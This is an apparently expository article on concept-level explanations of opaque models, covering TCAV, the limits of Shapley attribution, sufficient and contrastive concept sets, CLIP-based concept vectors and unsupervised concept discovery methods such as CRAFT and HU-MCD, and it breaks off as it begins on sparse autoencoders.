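# Concept-level explanations of opaque models: sufficient concept sets, counterfactual concept changes and how they are derived

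## Opaque models, concepts and the questions an explanation can answer

A concept-level explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties or objects that people can name, such as "wheels" in a photograph or "poor service" in a restaurant review. It belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make trained models understandable to the people who build, check or depend on them. Such explanations are needed for opaque models, which are trained models whose reasoning people cannot work out from their structure. Large neural networks are the main example. An image classifier runs a grid of pixel values through millions of learned numbers and returns the label "pickup". The model's owner can inspect every step of that calculation, but the steps are not expressed in terms of concepts such as a cargo bed.

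Most concept-level explanations use concept attribution, which scores each concept by its influence on the output. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) observe in *Beyond Attribution* that methods of this kind mostly neglect two other forms of explanation, sufficient conditions and counterfactuals. Attribution scores do not contain the information these two forms convey, as a model with three concepts can show.

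### Access, encoder and head

How an investigator can explain a model depends on how much of it they can access. With some models, they can only change the input and observe the output. Liu and colleagues cite closed commercial models such as GPT-4 and Gemini as a reason to want methods that work under this restriction. To find out whether the child in a photograph affected such a model's output, an investigator has to make a version of the photograph without the child, send it in and compare the outputs.

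With other models, the investigator can also read the internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its output, and can usually edit them and run the rest of the model on the result. The investigator can then divide the model into an encoder, which turns an input into a vector of activations called a representation, and a head, which turns the representation into a prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $M(x) = \text{head}(\text{enc}(x))$. The division is useful because networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in the representation space. These directions are called concept vectors, and investigators learn them from example inputs or from text descriptions.

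Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one input, and a global one describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or data set. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) also allows for a scope between these, a subgroup of inputs that share some attribute. The scopes are easy to confuse. Stripes may matter for the zebra class as a whole even if the model labels one particular zebra photograph because of the grass.

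### What counts as a concept

The term "concept" has no settled definition. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) collects several. One defines a concept as a high-level feature of the input that people can interpret and that is important for the model's decisions. Another, which the paper uses by default, defines it as anything a person can describe in natural language, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Researchers who work with images sometimes mean a meaningful region of the picture, and those who work in symbolic AI mean a logical predicate that gets its content from its relations to other predicates.

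The definition that requires a concept to be important to the model makes some findings hard to state. If an auditor found that a hiring model does not use gender, gender would not count as a concept. It therefore seems better to count any property or object that a person can name or recognise as a concept, and then to investigate whether it is important to the model. This broader definition includes the scene attributes ("sunny"), image qualities such as contrast, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours that Lee and colleagues list, and the topics that Liu and colleagues use for text.

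Whoever builds an explanation also has to choose a concept vocabulary, the list of concepts it may use. With "fluffy" and "ear" as separate concepts on the list, an explanation can show that both were present, but it cannot distinguish a fluffy ear from a smooth ear and a fluffy tail. And if the model relied on a watermark that isn't on the list, no explanation in that vocabulary will include it.

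### Scoring concepts with TCAV

The best-known concept attribution method is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced for neural networks. It needs readable activations. Take a concept vector $v_C$ of length one for the concept "striped", and let $h_k$ be the part of the network that turns a representation into a raw score for the class $k$, here "zebra". For an input $x$ with representation $f(x)$, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is a directional derivative:

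$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

In words: push the representation a tiny step towards "striped" and see how fast the zebra score rises or falls. That is a local quantity. To get a global one, Kim and colleagues compute it for every input labelled zebra, a set $X_k$, and report the share for which it is positive:

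$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If the derivative is positive for 170 of 200 zebra photographs, the score is 0.85. The score depends only on the derivative's sign, as Kim and colleagues point out. A concept that would raise the model's output for zebra on every photograph therefore gets a 1, whether the increase is slight or large.

A vector learned from random images also yields a score, so the method includes a significance test. Kim and colleagues relearn the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random counterexamples, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, the concepts that passed this test included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Kim and colleagues also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had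 trained the networks on gender categories.

In the TCAV researchers' most informative experiment, the right answer was approximately known. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture however often the captions were wrong, while for cucumbers their reliance varied with the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores followed both patterns, which is decent evidence that TCAV can identify which of two competing concepts a network relies on more. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the caption were removed from a particular picture, because TCAV scores are based on derivatives, which describe the effect of very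 small changes, and removing a caption is a large change. Canizales and colleagues make the same complaint about sensitivity scores in general, which they say don't let anyone judge whether a concept was necessary or sufficient for the output.

### Three questions

A person looking at a prediction may want to know how much each concept mattered, and concept attribution addresses that. They may also want to know which concepts were enough for the prediction, or what would have changed it.

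Sufficient concept sets address the question of what was enough. Suppose the vocabulary has $n$ concepts and the model predicts class $k$ for some input. Let $b$ be a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and let $F(b)$ be the model's prediction after an investigator erases every concept marked 0 and leaves those marked 1 alone. Concept erasure here means editing the representation so that the concept can no longer be read from it. Canizales and colleagues call a set $X$ sufficient when

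$$\forall b:\ (b_i = 1 \text{ for all } i \in X) \rightarrow F(b) = k$$

A set of concepts $X$ is sufficient for a prediction if the prediction stays the same as long as every concept in $X$ is kept, whatever happens to the rest of the vocabulary. The whole vocabulary is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any concept is removed. Canizales and colleagues found that "harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships.

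What would have changed the output has two kinds of answer. A contrastive concept set is a set whose removal changes the prediction while every other concept stays. The formal condition on a set $Y$ is

$$\exists b:\ (b_j = 1 \text{ for all } j \notin Y) \wedge F(b) \neq k$$

Strictly, the formula allows the investigator to erase part of $Y$ rather than all of it. This makes no difference for a minimal set, because no smaller part of it would be enough. For some of the ship pictures, one minimal set was "bay" and "countryside". Countryside had a negative strength, meaning that the representation pointed away from it, and erasing it removed that evidence too.

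A counterfactual concept change is more specific. It specifies a different output and the values that concepts would need to take for the model to produce it. For example, the model would have labelled the review positive if it had praised the food and left out the service. The change can add concepts as well as remove them.

According to Liu and colleagues, attributions help people decide whether to trust a model, sufficient conditions help them anticipate its behaviour on new inputs, and counterfactuals help them see how to get a different decision. If attribution scores determined the sufficient conditions and counterfactuals, a reader could work out both from the scores.

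### Why scores leave two of the questions open

An image classifier that outputs 1 for "pickup" and 0 otherwise might depend on only three concepts: wheels, cab and cargo bed. An AND model outputs 1 only if all three are present, an OR model if at least one is, and a majority model if at least two are. Given a picture with all three concepts, each model outputs 1.

For the scores, take Shapley values, which come from game theory and underlie SHAP, a very widely used attribution tool. Start with no concepts, add them one at a time, and credit each concept with the change in output at the moment it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the output when exactly the concepts in $S$ are present, and $N$ for the full set of $n$ concepts, the formula is

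$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Three concepts can be added in six orders. The output switches on when the last concept is added in the AND model, the first in the OR model, and the second in the majority model. Each concept is in each position in two of the six orders, so every concept scores 2/6, or 1/3, in all three models.

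| Model | Score of each concept | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/3 | all three together | any single concept |
| OR | 1/3 | any single concept | all three together |
| Majority | 1/3 | any pair | any pair |

The argument can now be set out in full:

1. A list of scores settles a question about a model's behaviour on an input only if any two models with the same list must agree on the answer.
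2. With absence as the baseline, the AND, OR and majority models have the same list when all three concepts are present.
3. The three models disagree about which concepts were enough, and also about which removals would have changed the output.

So the scores are not enough to answer either question. Painting the cargo bed, which scored 1/3, out of the picture changes the output of the AND model but not that of the OR or majority model.

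Whether the lists are the same depends on the baseline. SHAP starts from the model's average output rather than from absence. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) does the same, averaging over all combinations of feature values with equal weight. The scores must then add up to the actual output minus the average. The AND model outputs 1 for one of the eight combinations, so its concepts share 7/8 and get 7/24 each. Each concept gets 1/24 in the OR model and 1/6 in the majority model, so the lists are no longer the same.

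Changing the baseline alters which models look alike, but different models can still receive the same scores. For example, a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of the three concepts is present does so for four of the eight combinations, as the majority model does. Because the concepts are interchangeable in both models, each concept scores 1/6 in both. Yet any two concepts are sufficient in the majority model, whereas the odd-number model needs all three fixed and changes its output if any one is removed.

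With averaging, a feature that has no influence on the output for a given input can even score higher than the feature that guarantees it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two on/off features that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is on. When the first is off, the output is 3/2 or −1/2 depending on the second. With both on, the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0. The second feature has a Shapley value of 1/4, although changing it has no effect while the first stays on.

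Their remedy is a different game, in which a set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. A feature then scores zero exactly when it appears in no minimal sufficient set, which is an improvement. But every concept in the three pickup models again scores 1/3. The corrected scores reliably show whether a concept is involved, but still not how it combines with the others.

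TCAV does no better on this example. If each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, the rules can be written as polynomials: $abc$ for AND, $a+b+c-ab-ac-bc+abc$ for OR, and $ab+ac+bc-2abc$ for majority. When all three concepts are at full strength, the derivative with respect to any of them is 1 in the AND model and 0 in the other two. Over a set of such pictures, TCAV would therefore give every concept a score of 1 under AND and 0 under both OR and majority. An investigator might conclude that wheels, cab and cargo bed are irrelevant to the OR model, even though it depends only on them. Real networks will rarely have derivatives of exactly zero, but a model with plenty of redundant evidence should come close.

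*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that extends well beyond toy models. It covers any attribution method, such as SHAP, that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline, and linear means that a feature that does not interact with the others gets the score it would get on its own. For model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, uncountably many pairs of models share an attribution but respond in arbitrarily different ways when a feature changes. A user who relies on the scores alone cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting whether the output will rise or fall.

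The theorem is a worst-case guarantee over a whole class of models, and it concerns features with continuous values. It doesn't apply to linear models, and a plain gradient is enough for infinitesimally small changes. Within those limits, it undermines the common inference that a feature with a Shapley value near zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference about eligibility criteria and a measure of patient survival. They suggest repeatedly querying the model on the change one cares about, which is close to what the methods for finding concept sets do.

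### The case for scores

Defenders of scores have some good arguments. Scores are compact, since they reduce twenty concepts to twenty numbers and one ranking. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) describes the Shapley values as the unique explanation that satisfies certain properties, among them that the scores account for the whole output. But they are unique only once the game has been chosen, and Létoffé and his colleagues mostly dispute the choice of game. Scores also keep magnitudes. If removing the cab lowers a classifier's confidence in "pickup" from 99% to 51%, the prediction stays the same, so a concept set will not show the drop.

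Lists of minimal sufficient sets can be very long. A model that outputs 1 when at least ten of twenty concepts are present has 184,756 such sets for a picture that contains all twenty. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) favour set-based explanations, but concede in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* that people need some way to summarise them. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) analyses one such summary, which scores each feature by the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. In the pickup example, the score is 1 under AND, 1 under OR and 2 under majority. This distinguishes majority from the other two models, but still doesn't distinguish AND from OR, the two that differ most.

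The best defense of scores is to add interaction terms, which are numbers for combinations of concepts as well as for single ones. The coefficients in the polynomials above are one version. The coefficient for each pair is 0 under AND, −1 under OR and +1 under majority, so scores plus pairwise terms distinguish the three models.

With four concepts, Shapley values and pairwise interaction terms can fail to distinguish models that have different sufficient sets. For example, one model may need all four concepts and another at least three of the four. Both give every concept a Shapley value of 1/4, and in both polynomials the coefficients for single concepts and pairs are all zero. (Other definitions of an interaction term spread the higher coefficients over the pairs and would distinguish these two models.) The complete set of coefficients is always enough, because it reproduces the model's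 output for every combination of concepts, and those outputs determine the sufficient and contrastive sets. But the complete set has $2^n - 1$ members for $n$ concepts, over a million for twenty, so it is hardly compact.

The reply therefore works in principle but loses its main advantage. A reader doesn't need all 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, because any one of them shows which concepts would have been enough, whereas a single interaction coefficient is uninformative on its own. The lists may also be short in practice. Canizales and colleagues report that a few small sets accounted for the large majority of pictures in their image data. Scores remain a reasonable way to rank concepts but a poor basis for predicting what happens when one is removed.

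### Counterfactual, contrastive, sufficient

The literature uses "counterfactual" in conflicting ways. In explainable AI (XAI), a counterfactual explanation usually means an input similar to the original for which the model gives a different output, or a description of the difference between the two. In causal inference, a counterfactual is a query about what would have happened in a particular case under an intervention, given what actually happened. Bjøru and colleagues write it as $P(w_{do(v=v')} = w' \mid v, w)$, the probability that $w$ would have been $w'$ had someone set $v$ to $v'$, given the values actually observed. Answering it requires a causal model of how the variables affect one another. Suppose a portrait shows a blond man and the question is how a classifier would have labelled him had he been bald. A counterfactual in the XAI sense may switch "bald" on and leave "blond"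 on as well, while one in the causal sense would also switch "blond" off, because making him bald removes the blond hair.

Bjøru and colleagues call the XAI kind of counterfactual "contrastive" and reserve "counterfactual" for the causal kind. But "contrastive" already has a different meaning in work on explanation that draws on formal logic, where a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features which, if free to vary while the others stay fixed, allows the prediction to change. It need not state which new values would change the prediction or what the new prediction would be. The concept version of Canizales and colleagues keeps this meaning, except that concepts are erased rather than free to vary. (The same tradition calls minimal sufficient sets "abductive explanations".) It is safer to classify an explanation by what it lists. A contrastive concept set lists concepts to remove,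 while a counterfactual concept change gives new values for concepts and a new output.

"Sufficient" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the logical sense, a sufficient set preserves a prediction that the model has already made. The probability of sufficiency, which Bjøru and colleagues take from causal inference, is the probability that introducing a concept would bring about the output in a case where both are absent. The two senses give different results for the AND model. If a picture has wheels and a cab but no cargo bed, adding the bed is certain to switch the output to "pickup", but the cargo bed alone is not a sufficient set in the finished picture.

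## How concepts are found in a model's learned representations

Before an investigator can test whether the concept "harbour" was enough for a model to predict "ship", they have to find that concept in the model's activations, which often consist of 512 or more unlabelled numbers. The investigator can start with a word and look for a matching direction in the representation space, or start with the activations, look for patterns that recur across many inputs, and then try to work out what each pattern stands for.

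### Concept vectors from labelled examples

TCAV begins with a word. The investigator assembles a probe dataset, made up of positive examples that show the concept and negative examples, which are usually random images. They run both sets through the model up to some layer, record the activations, and train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, write this as a search for a vector $v_c$ and a number $b_c$ such that

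$$a \cdot v_c + b_c > 0 \ \text{ for positive examples}, \qquad a \cdot v_c + b_c \le 0 \ \text{ for negative examples}$$

where $a$ stands for the activations of one example. The classifier draws a flat boundary through the space, and $v_c$ points straight across it, from the side without the concept to the side with it. This is a concept activation vector, or CAV. The separation is rarely perfect, and accuracies of 80 to 95% are typical.

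The investigator supplies both the examples and the name, so the name is a guess about what distinguishes the two sets of images. If most of the striped photographs were taken outdoors and most of the random ones indoors, the "striped" vector will point partly towards "outdoors". Nicolson and colleagues examined three ways in which a vector can differ from its label. Much of their evidence comes from Elements, a collection of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. They built the collection, so they knew which concepts an accurate network had to use.

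The trouble starts with the choice of layer. A network has many layers, and a concept vector belongs to only one of them. Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. A vector $v_1$ in the earlier layer and a vector $v_2$ in the later one have the same effect on the model if, for every input,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

For this to hold, adding $v_1$ must shift the later activations by the same amount whatever the input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a smooth $f$ can meet this condition only if it is linear, apart from a constant and a component that repeats with a period of exactly $v_1$. Networks don't meet it. Many replace negative activations with zero, for example, so adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 has no effect. In a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs,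 even a vector optimised to match the earlier layer's "striped" vector did not match it exactly.

TCAV scores can depend on which layer the investigator chooses. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although classifiers could detect shapes at every layer with more than 93% accuracy. To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement between layers from 0, where the layers split evenly on the direction of the effect, to 1, where they all agree. The averages were high, at 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet. But 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest.

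A vector can also mix its concept with another concept, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first version, every colour could go with every shape; in the second, only triangles could be red; and in the third, red and triangle always appeared together. They compared the "red" and "triangle" vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The first network showed no positive association between the two, and the second showed a small one. In the third, the "red" vector was almost as similar to the "triangle" vector as to other vectors trained for "red".

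The second network also had to recognise striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. It correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. TCAV still gave red a high score. The same entanglement affects concept sets, because an investigator who removes "red" from a representation may also remove part of "triangle".

A concept vector may be tied to a position in the image. The layers of a convolutional network, the classic design for image recognition, preserve roughly where in the image each activation came from. If the positive examples all have stripes on the left, the vector will represent "stripes on the left". An investigator can check for this by plotting the vector's size at each position, and can also use such vectors to test whether a network takes position into account. When the class was "striped triangles on the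 left", the left-hand "striped" vector scored high, while the right-hand one often did no better than a random vector, as expected for a network that does.

Nicolson and colleagues then tried CAVs on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Experts had labelled twelve clinical concepts in a set of lesion photographs, and the researchers added three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were 50 to 65% accurate, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the negatives were images in which the experts had marked the concept as absent. However, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now more similar to the vector for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two classifiers shared negative examples.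 Both had learned to separate lesions with vascular structures from lesions without them, so both vectors may largely have represented the presence of visible vessels.

The problem was hard to see from the TCAV scores. Irregular clinical features counted towards a malignant diagnosis, as a dermatologist would expect, and for many concepts the scores agreed across layers, so someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the network reasons like a doctor. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful scores. They recommend training vectors at several layers and checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, which takes little effort and would have revealed the problem here.

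### Probe datasets and concepts that are hard to learn

The positive examples matter at least as much as the negative ones. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, both collections of photographs with labelled objects. On each dataset, they trained one vector for each of 32 concepts. Given one photograph with a concept and one without, the vectors ranked the one with the concept higher about 90% of the time. Yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept averaged less than 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

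That number may overstate the problem, because activations usually fill only part of the representation space. Two vectors can differ a lot in directions where no images lie and still sort real images in much the same way. But other results from Ramaswamy and colleagues don't depend on cosine similarity. When they used a different method to label 123 individual neurons, 60 of them got very different labels from the two datasets. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also fitted a weighted sum of concepts to the classifier's predictions, and "dog" was among the top concepts for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences of this kind explain the results. They advise using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data,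 but concede that few datasets with concept labels exist.

They also asked whether a model could plausibly have learned the concepts in its explanations. "Bathroom, because of the toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet and infers the bathroom from it. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations, and compared them with the scene classifier on a measure of precision that adjusts for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. In a dataset of birds, the gap between the concepts and the species was larger still, at 2.3% against 65.9%. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that best explained them:

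| Label | Precision (adjusted) |
|---|---|
| bathroom (the class) | 43.3% |
| toilet | 39.9% |
| shower | 18.8% |
| countertop | 12.6% |
| bathtub | 11.1% |
| screen door | 9.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easy to learn, and that investigators should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They also recommend a limit of 32 concepts, for the sake of readers. The claim about correctness seems too strong. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, so a network could recognise bathrooms reliably from a set of poorly recognised parts. The finding does undermine the idea that a network identifies a toilet and a bathtub before classifying a scene as a bathroom. "Screen door", at 9.6%, is probably better evidence of which photographs contain screen doors than of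 what the network recognised.

### Concept vectors from text

Collecting labelled examples for hundreds of concepts is slow. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, can provide concept vectors without them. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place an image and a caption that fits it near each other in one shared space. An investigator can therefore get a vector for "wheels" by encoding the word with the text encoder.

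Canizales and colleagues insert each concept into dozens of caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of the {}" and "a drawing of a {}", and average the results so that the wording of any one caption matters less. They then subtract a mean and scale the vector to length one:

$$\vec{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} E_{\text{txt}}(t) - \mu_{\text{txt}}\right)$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of captions for the concept, $E_{\text{txt}}$ is CLIP's text encoder, $\sigma$ does the scaling, and $\mu_{\text{txt}}$ is the average over about 13,000 words common in image captions. The image vectors are centred on an average image in the same way. Centring is necessary because CLIP places images and texts in two separate cones of the shared space, so much of the difference between an image and a text comes only from their being different kinds of input. After centring, the cosine similarity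 between an image and a concept can serve as the concept's strength in that image.

This gives a vector in CLIP's space, whereas the model under investigation has a space of its own. To connect the two, the investigator runs the same images through both models and fits a linear map by least squares:

$$\min_{W,\,d}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left\| W\,\text{enc}(x) + d - E_{\text{img}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

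The matrix $W$ and the vector $d$ map the model's representation of an image to a prediction of CLIP's representation of the same image. The set $D$ needs no concept labels. For a model and a version of CLIP that both use 512 numbers per image, the map has 262,656 adjustable values, far fewer than most neural networks have.

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), which introduced the technique, reports that a single linear layer was enough to align surprisingly diverse vision models with CLIP. Once aligned, the models could classify images into categories described only in words. They were sometimes more accurate than CLIP, despite being much smaller and trained on a fraction of the data. These results are good evidence that the linear map preserves broad categories, but weaker evidence that it preserves the parts and attributes that make up most of a concept vocabulary.

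### When the map fits badly

Canizales and colleagues tested whether their maps preserve concepts. They mapped a model's representation of some photographs to CLIP's space and back, and used ordinary CAVs to measure how strongly concepts registered before and after. For VGG19, an older vision model, "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44 while "wings" rose from 0.00 to 0.33, so the mapping alone, without any edits, almost erased a clear difference between the two concepts. They attribute this to the difficulty of mapping between VGG19's 4,096 numbers and CLIP's 512. ResNet18, a more compact model, did better, and its score for "horns" fell only from 0.77 to 0.65. They count ResNet18's results as a pass, but this is a lenient standard because the relative change for "wings" was about 65%.

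After erasing a concept in CLIP's space, investigators have to map the edited vector back to the model's own space before feeding it to the model's head. One way is to use the pseudoinverse of $W$, the closest available substitute for an inverse of the map into CLIP's space. When Canizales and colleagues erased "wheels" in a test on photographs with wheels and mapped the result back this way, the concept's strength rose from 0.93 to 10.6. A possible reason is that if $W$ shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, the pseudoinverse stretches it a hundredfold, along with any small error the edit introduced in that direction.

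They therefore fitted a second least-squares map, from CLIP's space to the model's. It worked much better, but not always well. In the same test, erasing "wheels" lowered that concept's strength from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing the unrelated concept "ears" also lowered the strength of "wheels", to 0.84. If most of the drop comes from mapping to CLIP's space and back, an investigator can learn little about wheels from a changed prediction. With ResNet18, erasing "wings" lowered its strength from 0.18 to −0.27, which is closer to the intended effect.

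A map can also mislead even when it fits well, because least squares uses any correlation in $D$ that helps predict CLIP's representation. If nearly all the cows in $D$ stand on grass, the map can predict CLIP's "grass" from whatever the model computes about cows, and "grass" will seem to be present in a model that never represented it. This is another case of entanglement, and the low fitting error would make it hard to notice.

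### Choosing the words

New concepts are easy to add when they are defined by text, so researchers have to decide which ones to include. Canizales and colleagues started with the 13,000 caption words, kept those that also appear in a dictionary of words with well-defined meanings, and dropped near-duplicates and words too close to the class names, which left 1,500. They then kept the concepts with the greatest average strength, positive or negative, which left between 150 and 300 per model. To check that a vocabulary was large enough, they erased all its concepts at once and counted the images for which the prediction changed. If a model still predicts "truck" after every concept on the list is erased, the list must be missing something the model relies on.

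*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same linear map but builds a separate list of candidate descriptions for each image instead of using a fixed vocabulary. A language model and a vision-language model propose the descriptions, and the method ranks them by cosine similarity. Explanations of different images are harder to compare because each draws on its own list.

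CLIP can also help name parts of a model that an investigator has already found. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) map individual components of a network, such as single neurons, into CLIP's space. An investigator can then search a model's neurons by typing in a word, and the process needs no human labelling. Dreyer and colleagues used it to check whether a melanoma classifier follows the ABCDE rule, a doctors' checklist of asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution, and to find neurons tied to misleading correlations in the training data. Because the names come from CLIP, they are only reliable for concepts that CLIP represents well.

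### Concepts discovered without labels

The alternative is to let the activations determine the concepts. An influential early method, ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), needs only images of one class. It cuts each image into segments, resizes every segment to the model's input size, fills the surrounding area with a neutral colour, and records the activations. It then clusters segments with similar activations and treats each cluster as a concept. A person names each concept by looking at its segments, and TCAV scores its importance.

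*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) lists several weaknesses of ACE. A segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and a road. The user has to choose the layer. ACE also discards outliers by rules of thumb, which loses an unknown amount of information. Perhaps most seriously, the neutral filling isn't neutral to the model, which may react to its colour or to the outline of the segment.

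CRAFT uses rectangular crops instead, which need no filling and which modern models often see during training. Its first step is to collect the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, since the aim is to explain the model and not the human labels. The activations of $n$ crops form a table $A$, with one row per crop and one column for each of the $p$ activations. CRAFT then approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones, a technique called non-negative matrix factorization:

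$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| A - U W^{\top} \right\|_F^2$$

The $r$ columns of $W$ are the concept vectors, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. (This $W$ is unrelated to the map to CLIP.) Suppose there are three activations and two concept vectors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. Because no entry may be negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce vectors that correspond to parts of things. Unlike clustering, this method allows one crop to contain several concepts.

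A person interprets a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues interpreted the concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If the crops make no sense together, CRAFT takes the 10% that contain the most of the concept and repeats the factorization on them at an earlier layer. The reasoning is that a classifier gradually merges everything belonging to a class as it nears its output, so an incoherent concept may separate into coherent ones at an earlier layer.

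Naming a concept leaves a lot of room for interpretation. When a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, CRAFT traced this to two concepts that Fel and colleagues describe as "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter because people often wear ski pants to shovel snow. CRAFT returned only a vector and a set of image crops for each concept, and people supplied the names and the explanation after looking at the crops. Their explanation is persuasive and may well be right, but "padded fabric" might also have fitted the crops labelled "ski pants".

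### Concepts with more than one dimension

The methods so far give each concept a single direction. But a network might use several directions to represent wheels, which differ in size, angle and colour. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) describes HU-MCD, which therefore treats a concept as a subspace, a flat region spanned by a few directions.

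It starts with SAM (the Segment Anything Model), which outlines the objects and parts in an image. HU-MCD passes each segment through the network with a mask that suppresses activations from outside it, so that there is no need for resizing or filler. It clusters the resulting activations and summarises each cluster by its main directions of variation. Anything that the concept subspaces don't cover goes into a remainder. The representation $\phi$ of an image is then a sum of one part per concept and the remainder $\phi_\perp$. If the head is linear, with weights $w_k$ for class $k$, the raw score for the class splits up in the same way (leaving aside any constant):

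$$w_k \cdot \phi = \sum_i w_k \cdot \phi_i + w_k \cdot \phi_\perp$$

The remainder improves on ACE because it shows how much of the score the discovered concepts don't explain. In Grobrügge and colleagues' illustrative example, the concepts cover 0.66 of the total, so they don't capture about a third of what the model uses for that class.

In a test of whether people could understand the concepts, 41 participants each saw an image with one region highlighted and picked the matching concept from five, each represented by example segments. They chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, the method HU-MCD builds on. Participants also said which concepts they recognised and described those in a word or two. They recognised 67% of HU-MCD's concepts, and their descriptions agreed with one another more than those for the other methods. One recognisable concept was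 a human hand, which the network associated with a species of frog, presumably because people hold frogs up for the camera.

Some of this success follows from the design. SAM learned from outlines that people had drawn, so every candidate concept is a region that a person might have marked. If a network relies on a slight blur or a colour cast over the whole image, SAM cannot outline that cue, and it ends up in the remainder at best. The participants' results therefore show that HU-MCD returns recognisable concepts, but not that the network mostly uses recognisable ones. Even though SAM favours recognisable regions, a third of the concepts remained unrecognisable.

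### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders apply a similar idea on a larger scale, especially to language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce another model's activations by way of a long list of numbers, most of which must be zero for any given input. In a standard version, it computes

$$z = \max(0,\ W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d z + b_d$$

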